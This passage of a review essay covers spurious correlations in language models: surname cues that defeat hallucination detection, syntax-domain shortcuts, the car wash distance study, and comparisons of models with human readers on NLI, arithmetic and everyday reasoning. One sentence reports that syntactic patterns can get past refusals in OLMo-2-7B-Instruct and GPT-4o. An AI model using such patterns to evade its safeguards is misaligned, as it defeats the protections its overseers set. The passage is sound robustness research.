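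The paper's test cases come from four existing datasets. On household tasks, adding a memory system called A-Mem to Qwen3.6-27B raised its accuracy from 51.9% to 76.3%. It also raised the rate of spurious reasoning, from 10.6% to 39.5% for recorded common causes and from 7.3% to 61.8% for unrecorded ones. Part of this increase comes from the comparison itself, because an agent without memory has no misleading notes to retrieve. The figure for unrecorded causes also depends on an algorithm that assigns associations to this category largely by elimination.

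### Surnames and confident errors

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods (hallucinations), and many methods for detecting them look for signs of uncertainty. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested whether a spurious correlation can defeat these methods. They invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer. A person's surname determined the associated attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise that attribute was random. They trained small models on data about half of these people.

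As ρ increased towards 0.9, most detection methods became much worse at identifying hallucinations. The methods included measures of the model's uncertainty and a classifier trained on its internal representations. Continuing the training of SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters, produced the same result.

They also trained models to answer "I don't know" about people who were not in the data. When the correlation was stronger, the models refused less often and recalled fewer facts about the people they had seen. Models with 1 billion parameters did no better in this respect than models with 100 million.

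The log-odds rule suggests why confidence does not distinguish guesses from remembered facts here. At ρ = 0.9, a guess based on the surname is right at least 90% of the time for a stranger from the same population. High confidence in such a guess is then justified, but the wrong guesses look as certain as the right ones.

For released models, the cue's strength in training is unknown, so Wang and colleagues used Wikipedia as a proxy. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open models the short factual questions in a test called SimpleQA, took the most common of ten answers, and computed

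J = (articles that mention both) / (articles that mention either)

for the names in the question and those in the answer. Where J was higher, the models reported more confidence and repeated the same answer more often. For the two smaller models, detection methods also became less accurate, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the highest overlap.

This part of the study is much weaker evidence about spurious correlations. Paris and France share many articles because Paris is the capital of France, so a high J does not make an association spurious. The models may simply be more confident about familiar subjects. Editing the names in the questions would have tested directly whether the models rely on these associations, but Wang and colleagues did not do this.

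### Sentence patterns linked to subjects

Word order can also become a cue. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three OLMo-2 models on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each kind of fact, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work, its own sequence of parts of speech. They then changed the words or the sequence and measured how often the models still completed the fact.

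| Model size | Training sentence (%) | Antonyms (%) | Random words, same pattern (%) | Paraphrase (%) | Sentence from another domain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93 | 90 | 24 | 53 | 42 |
| 7 billion | 92 | 90 | 22 | 75 | 51 |
| 13 billion | 94 | 93 | 13 | 84 | 40 |

Shaib and colleagues attribute the fall in the last column to reliance on a link between syntax and domain. Unfamiliar wording alone probably doesn't explain the 13-billion-parameter model's fall, because the paraphrases were also unfamiliar and it scored 84% on them, compared with 40% on sentences that belonged to another domain. For the smallest model the difference was only 11 points, so much of its fall could come from unfamiliar wording.

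Accuracy collapsed on the sentences with random words, even though they keep the sequence of parts of speech. The pattern alone was therefore not enough to produce the answer, and the models also needed a sentence that read naturally. Substituting antonyms changed the meaning but left most of the sentence readable, so the high scores there may show that the models ignored the verb and answered from the names.

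Shaib and colleagues also tested models they had not trained, using prompt patterns from FLAN, a public collection of instructions. On tweets, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on prompts reworded with synonyms fell from 85% to 48% when the pattern came from another domain. Llama-4-Maverick's accuracy was 33% in both cases, and on natural language inference it fell only from 84% to 81%. They report signs of the effect in GPT-4o as well, and say that such patterns can be used to get past refusals in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and GPT-4o. Their test assumes that the analyst knows which datasets the model was trained on. Outsiders can't confirm that a closed model like GPT-4o was trained on FLAN, so the origin of the effect there is uncertain.

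### Distance as a cue in models from 2026

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the most recent test of deployed models, studies cues that nobody had planted. It uses a question that circulated online in February 2026, along with similar ones. The question asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there.

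One study asked seven open-weight models whether to walk or drive to a car wash, varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and measured the log-odds of "walk" against "drive". Distance should make no difference, because the car has to be there to be washed. In every model, however, the log-odds changed with distance in nearly the same way as they did for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance does matter. Needing the car only shifted the log-odds towards driving, by 2.0 to 10.1 depending on the model. At 100 metres, six of the seven models favoured walking to the car wash. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, chose driving because it had only a weak preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

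The models therefore added up the two considerations as evidence, when one of them alone should have determined the answer. Distance is usually a good reason to walk or drive, so it is more like negation in NLI than like the name of site A. The error is to use it regardless of context.

For models that return only text, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions, which human raters validated. In one version of each pair an unstated constraint applies, and in the other a small edit removes it. If the user is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, for example, walking is fine. Let p₁ be the share of answers that choose the constrained action, such as driving, when the constraint applies, and p₀ the share when it doesn't. They define

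selectivity = p₁ − p₀.

A model that always recommends driving has a perfect p₁ but a selectivity of zero. The table shows five of the ten models, as they were in July 2026.

| Model | p₁ | p₀ | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
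| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Every model applied constraints that weren't there more often than it missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, but it chose the constrained action in 18% of the answers where no constraint required it. The human figures somewhat overstate how well people did, because the same ratings determined which pairs entered the test.

The ten models still had trouble when an object had to be at the destination, as in the original car wash problem. They chose correctly 73% of the time on average, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of constraint. GPT-5.4 chose correctly only 47% of the time.

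Changing the prompt helped little. Li and colleagues tried three instructions, such as listing the conditions that the goal requires, on each of four models. Only one of the twelve combinations gave a statistically reliable improvement in selectivity, and that improvement was 0.04. They also found that a language model judge could miss correct behaviour. When they told GPT-5.4 about the constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in the versions where the constraint no longer applied. Without that information, its judgments agreed with the known choices in all 480 cases.

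## Comparing models with human readers

In the car wash study, the same human ratings selected the test questions and supplied the score for comparison with the models. Research on spurious correlations uses people in three ways:

- as the source of correct labels, when annotators decide what a text means;
- as a standard for which features ought to matter, when a researcher assumes that a careful reader would ignore the cue;
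- as subjects, when a researcher measures the answers people actually give.

Which label readers choose, what influences their choice, and what should influence it are separate questions, but researchers often treat evidence about one as evidence about another. Annotators may agree that a film review is positive even if the name of the website influenced them. A researcher's argument that readers should ignore the name does not show that they do, and the name can influence most readers without being a correct basis for their judgment.

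### Disagreement about the correct label

Each pair in the SNLI and MNLI test data has labels from five annotators, and the majority label counts as correct. To test how stable these majorities are, *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 pairs on which only three of the five annotators had agreed. The new majority differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs, which is 3.8% and 5.1% of the full sets. The true shares of the full sets could be higher, because pairs with more agreement did not get new labels.

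In one pair, the premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral. In another pair, readers split 50 to 50 on whether a person gliding with a parachute is "falling to safety".

Some of the changes occurred because the original panels were small. If 60% of readers would choose neutral and 40% entailment, a majority of five random readers will choose entailment 32% of the time. The new annotators had also passed a qualification test and received corrections when they got clear cases wrong, which may have taught them a stricter reading of "definitely correct".

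Nie and colleagues found that models such as BERT and RoBERTa were almost perfectly accurate on pairs where readers agreed and barely better than chance on pairs where readers disagreed most. A wrong answer on a disputed pair is therefore poor evidence that a model relies on a cue. Disputed labels also make ordinary tests less informative. By the earlier estimate, getting every exception to the overlap heuristic wrong lowers a model's accuracy on MNLI by less than 0.1 percentage points, while using a larger panel of readers changes about 5% of the labels.

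Counterfactual edits have the same problem, because an edit keeps the correct label only if readers agree on what that label is. In the check of UNMASK's edits, for example, whether "rarely" could replace "never" depended on how strict the reviewer was.

### A graph of how a person should solve a problem

Researchers use people as a standard for models most explicitly in work on arithmetic. In *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022) draw a graph of how a person might solve a word problem and measure how far a language model departs from it.

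In one of their problems, Mark has 12 trees, plants 13 more, and the model has to give the total. Let N be the numbers (12 and 13), O the operation (addition), Z the wording that has no bearing on the operation, Y the correct answer (25), and f(X) the model's answer. A person works out the operation from the text, applies it to the numbers and reports the result:

O → Y ← N, with Y → f(X).

Two further arrows are undesired. Z → f(X) means that irrelevant wording affects the answer. N → f(X) means that particular numbers affect the answer other than through the correct result, perhaps because a number such as "100" appeared especially often in the training data.

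To measure these effects, they change the problem in four ways:

| Change | Correct answer | Effect it measures | Desired size |
|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers with the same result, such as 20 and 5 | Same | Direct effect of the numbers | Low |
| New numbers with a different result | Different | Total effect of the numbers | High |
| A new story with the same operation | Same | Direct effect of the wording | Low |
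| A new story with a different operation | Different | Total effect of the text | High |

The simpler of their two measures is the share of problems for which the model's most probable answer changes. The other uses the probabilities P before the change and P′ after it:

½ · [(P(y) − P′(y)) / P′(y) + (P′(y′) − P(y′)) / P(y′)],

where y and y′ are the correct answers before and after. A model with high total effects is *sensitive*, and one with low direct effects is *robust*. Neither is enough alone, because a model that answers 10 to every problem is perfectly robust, while one that answers at random changes its answer almost every time.

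### Results for arithmetic, old and new

Stolfo and colleagues tested thirteen models, from small versions of GPT-2 to the GPT-3 model Davinci-003, all of them now outdated. Most of the models before GPT-3 changed their answers almost as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it changed. Davinci-003 did much better on problems with two numbers, changing its answer 17% of the time when the numbers changed but the correct answer did not. On problems with three numbers, this rose to 87%.

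The direct effect of the numbers reflects arithmetic difficulty as well as spurious correlation. A model may get 100 + 100 right and 137 + 63 wrong because the second sum is harder, and the measure counts this as an undesired effect. The jump to 87% could come largely from such mistakes, especially because the models had to answer without written working. The direct effect of wording has a similar weakness, because replacing one story with another changes many features at once.

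Stolfo and colleagues say they do not claim to know how people solve these problems, yet they describe their work as the first to quantify differences between the causal mechanisms of human reasoning and those of models. Their results show how far the models depart from a plausible standard, but people might depart from it too.

Newer tests often add irrelevant information, which changes Z but not Y. The best known is GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2025). *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) reports that one irrelevant clause lowered accuracy by up to 65%, and that Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning.

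Other tests suggest that the type of clause and the model both matter. In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), irrelevant sentences without numbers made little difference to most models, but those with numbers significantly reduced the performance of all but four commercial models, which dropped slightly. This may be because school problems rarely include a number the solver doesn't need, so a number is a cue to use it. *BanglaMATH* (2025) added one to four irrelevant details to school problems in Bangla and concluded that neither Gemini 2.5 Flash nor DeepSeek V3 was strongly robust to them.

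*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) put the error in the worked steps rather than in the problem. A mathematical mistake in the steps lowered accuracy by 56% for Gemma 3 4B and 58% for Ministral 3B, but by only 7% for GPT-5.2 and 3% for a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The human standard is less clear here, because a careful solver would check the steps, but someone told to continue from a colleague's working might reasonably trust it.

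### How people did on HANS

McCoy and colleagues also tested people on HANS. Crowd workers averaged 76% and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers scored 75% on pairs where the answer was entailment and 77% on the others, while BERT averaged 97% and 12%. A person who followed the overlap heuristic would have had scores as uneven as BERT's, so the heuristic is unlikely to explain most of the human errors.

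The 76% comes from the more attentive half of the sample, 95 of the 200 crowd workers. McCoy and colleagues dropped the other 105 for getting at least one of ten control questions wrong. The two sentences were identical in five of these questions, and the hypothesis added a negation in the other five. Someone who used the overlap heuristic could have answered all ten correctly, so the controls removed careless workers without removing users of the heuristic.

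Balanced averages may also hide sentence types on which people do use a shortcut. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment in which people read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic". Some said afterwards that Jerry had played the violin, as the subsequence heuristic predicts.

GPT-4o scores 82% on HANS, which is above the crowd workers' score and well below the linguists', so whether a model matches human performance depends on which group it is compared with. The correct labels follow from the grammar of the templates and don't depend on either group's answers.

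### Attacks written by people and by programs

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes and colleagues (2021) asked 43 crowd workers to attack a RoBERTa sentiment classifier. Each worker replaced single words in IMDB reviews, trying to preserve meaning and grammar. The interface highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and showed its new prediction after each attempt. Four programs attacked the same 170 reviews, and other people then rated the sentiment of the altered reviews.

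The last column of the table gives the average number of times an attacker queried the classifier per successful attack that kept the original sentiment.

| Attacker | Success (%) | Successful texts that kept their sentiment (%) | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8 | 58 | 11 |
| TextFooler | 99.4 | 93 | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100 | 82 | 140,956 |
| BAE | 43.0 | 82 | 293 |
| GeneticAttack | 38.2 | 86 | 3,558 |

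People needed far fewer attempts, but their successful edits changed the sentiment much more often. Readers mostly found the successful human and automatic attacks about equally natural.

A long review can keep its overall sentiment when one phrase changes, which may reconcile TextFooler's 93% with the finding by Morris and colleagues that its replacements often change the meaning. In a review that called a film one of the "dullest" the writer had seen, TextFooler changed that word to "neatest". Readers still rated the review 1.0, where 1 means very negative, presumably because of the rest of the text.

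These ratings do not show that people are harder to fool than RoBERTa, because the programs kept changing each review until RoBERTa misclassified it, while nobody searched for changes that would mislead readers. Mozes and colleagues also counted the sentiment as changed when readers disagreed with the original label. If they had treated that label as correct, they would have counted the same ratings as human errors.

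### Partial inputs and an imagined learner

Classifiers that see only the hypothesis do well on SNLI, and critics have inferred that models trained on the full pairs ignore the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, respond with a thought experiment in which a person who learned the task with the premises hidden would have to use annotation artefacts, but might learn to do it properly if the premises were visible.

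This is a plausible argument, but they did not test it on people. The human work in the study was editing and labeling. One author rewrote premises so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same, and the other labeled the new pairs without seeing the intended answer. Their agreement was substantial (a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect). This supports the labels, but it does not show whether people learn to ignore artefacts.

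In the experiment, RoBERTa scored 70% on SNLI when trained on hypotheses alone and 91% when trained on the full pairs. Srikanth and Rudinger then chose 300 pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labeled correctly, and edited their premises. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", they moved the girl in the premise from a green field to the Sahara and put her on the ox, which changed the label from contradiction to entailment.

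The full RoBERTa model scored 76% to 90% for five of the six possible label changes, so it did use the premise. When the label changed from neutral to entailment, it scored only 42%, although Srikanth and Rudinger describe its accuracy as consistently above 70%. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the test to more tasks and datasets and found that models may still rely on part of the input, depending on the task and dataset.

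A researcher could test people by showing them only the hypotheses and asking them to guess the labels, then showing them full pairs in which the premise makes that guess wrong. The first test would show how well people can use the artefacts, and the second whether they still use them when they have better evidence.

### Human shortcuts in reasoning

People also let irrelevant content affect their reasoning. For example, they may accept the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" because the conclusion is true, even though it does not follow from the premises. Psychologists call this a content effect.

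*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen et al., 2022) compared people and language models on natural language inference, on judging syllogisms, and on the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to check an "if–then" rule. In all three tasks, people and models were more accurate when the content supported the correct inference, so belief in the conclusion is a cue for both.

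*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) is the most direct recent comparison. It gave 142 people and 46 language models the same short everyday scenarios, each with two possible answers. In one scenario, soup is on a table, someone turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Many scenarios differed from another by a single word.

People averaged 71% accuracy. Gemma 4 12B matched their pattern of errors across problem types most closely (r = 0.89), although its accuracy was only 61%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, but they matched the human pattern less well because they avoided mistakes that people often made.

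Irrelevant details could have large effects on people's answers. For example, 79% said that coffee on the table would get colder after someone turned on the stove, but fewer than 1% said this about stew. Carelessness doesn't fully explain such errors, since people in a second group of 70 tended to repeat their mistakes when asked the same question again.

Misunderstanding is harder to rule out. Readers may assume that a story would mention the stove only if it mattered, and so imagine the stew being heated. If the majority answer counted as correct, as in SNLI, the answer for the stew would be "warmer". Studdiford and Lupyan take "colder" as correct and count the majority as wrong, though they acknowledge that the scenarios are somewhat ambiguous.

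They also looked for the parts of the models responsible for the resemblance. For each problem, they made three edits that changed the relation that determines the answer, such as "North of" to "South of", and three that changed irrelevant content, such as "painting" to "mountain". They copied the activity of individual attention heads (small components that pass information between words) from the edited prompt into the original and recorded how far the answer shifted. Disabling the heads most sensitive to irrelevant content reduced the models' agreement with people more than disabling heads sensitive to the relation or heads chosen at random.

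Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that these models resemble people because they match patterns. Disabling the content-sensitive heads also reduced accuracy more than the other two interventions did, so some of the lost resemblance may come from general damage to the models. The experiment could not examine the mechanism in people, who may make the same errors for another reason.

Even so, the behavioural results weaken the common argument that sensitivity to irrelevant wording sets models apart from people. A model that changes its answer when an irrelevant word changes falls short of careful reasoning, but it may be doing what most people do. The drop that Mirzadeh and colleagues found would show a difference from people only if people did better on the same altered problems.

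### When a model should match people

Matching people is a sound criterion when the label records how people understand a text. If a model predicts whether readers will find a review favourable, a cue that does not affect readers should not change the prediction when the content stays the same. Nie and colleagues argue for comparing a model's probabilities with the whole distribution of human answers when readers disagree. The researcher still has to choose which readers to use. Bell and Wang point out that most psychological research draws its participants from Western, educated and rich societies, and that some findings about visual perception do not hold elsewhere.

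People's judgments about relevance can also be useful, even if they are not a complete standard. In experiments by Kaushik and colleagues, adding noise to the words people had edited affected a simple classifier as predicted, but adding noise to words chosen by attention or gradients did not.

Similarity to human behaviour is a poor way to judge models when the correct answer does not depend on what people think. In the everyday scenarios, it would favour Gemma 4 12B over DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 was 29 points more accurate. Human scores are still useful for checking the test, because a question that careful people fail may be ambiguously worded or wrongly labelled.

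A model may also be right to use a cue that people miss. Suppose satisfied film reviewers write slightly shorter sentences, which readers may not notice. If the label is the star rating the reviewer chose, sentence length is evidence about it. A model can reasonably use that evidence if reviewers in the new domain write in the same way and nobody has a reason to imitate the style. If the label instead comes from annotators who judge only the content, sentence length helps only a model that has not fully understood that content.

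A cue is unsafe because its association with the label may not hold in a new setting, not because people ignore it. Bell and Wang describe a model for detecting pneumonia that used a metal token which technicians place on the patient during a chest X-ray. A doctor would not base a diagnosis on the token, but the stronger objection is that its position differs between hospitals, so its association with pneumonia may not hold in a new one. If doctors started using the token, the model would resemble them more closely without becoming more reliable.
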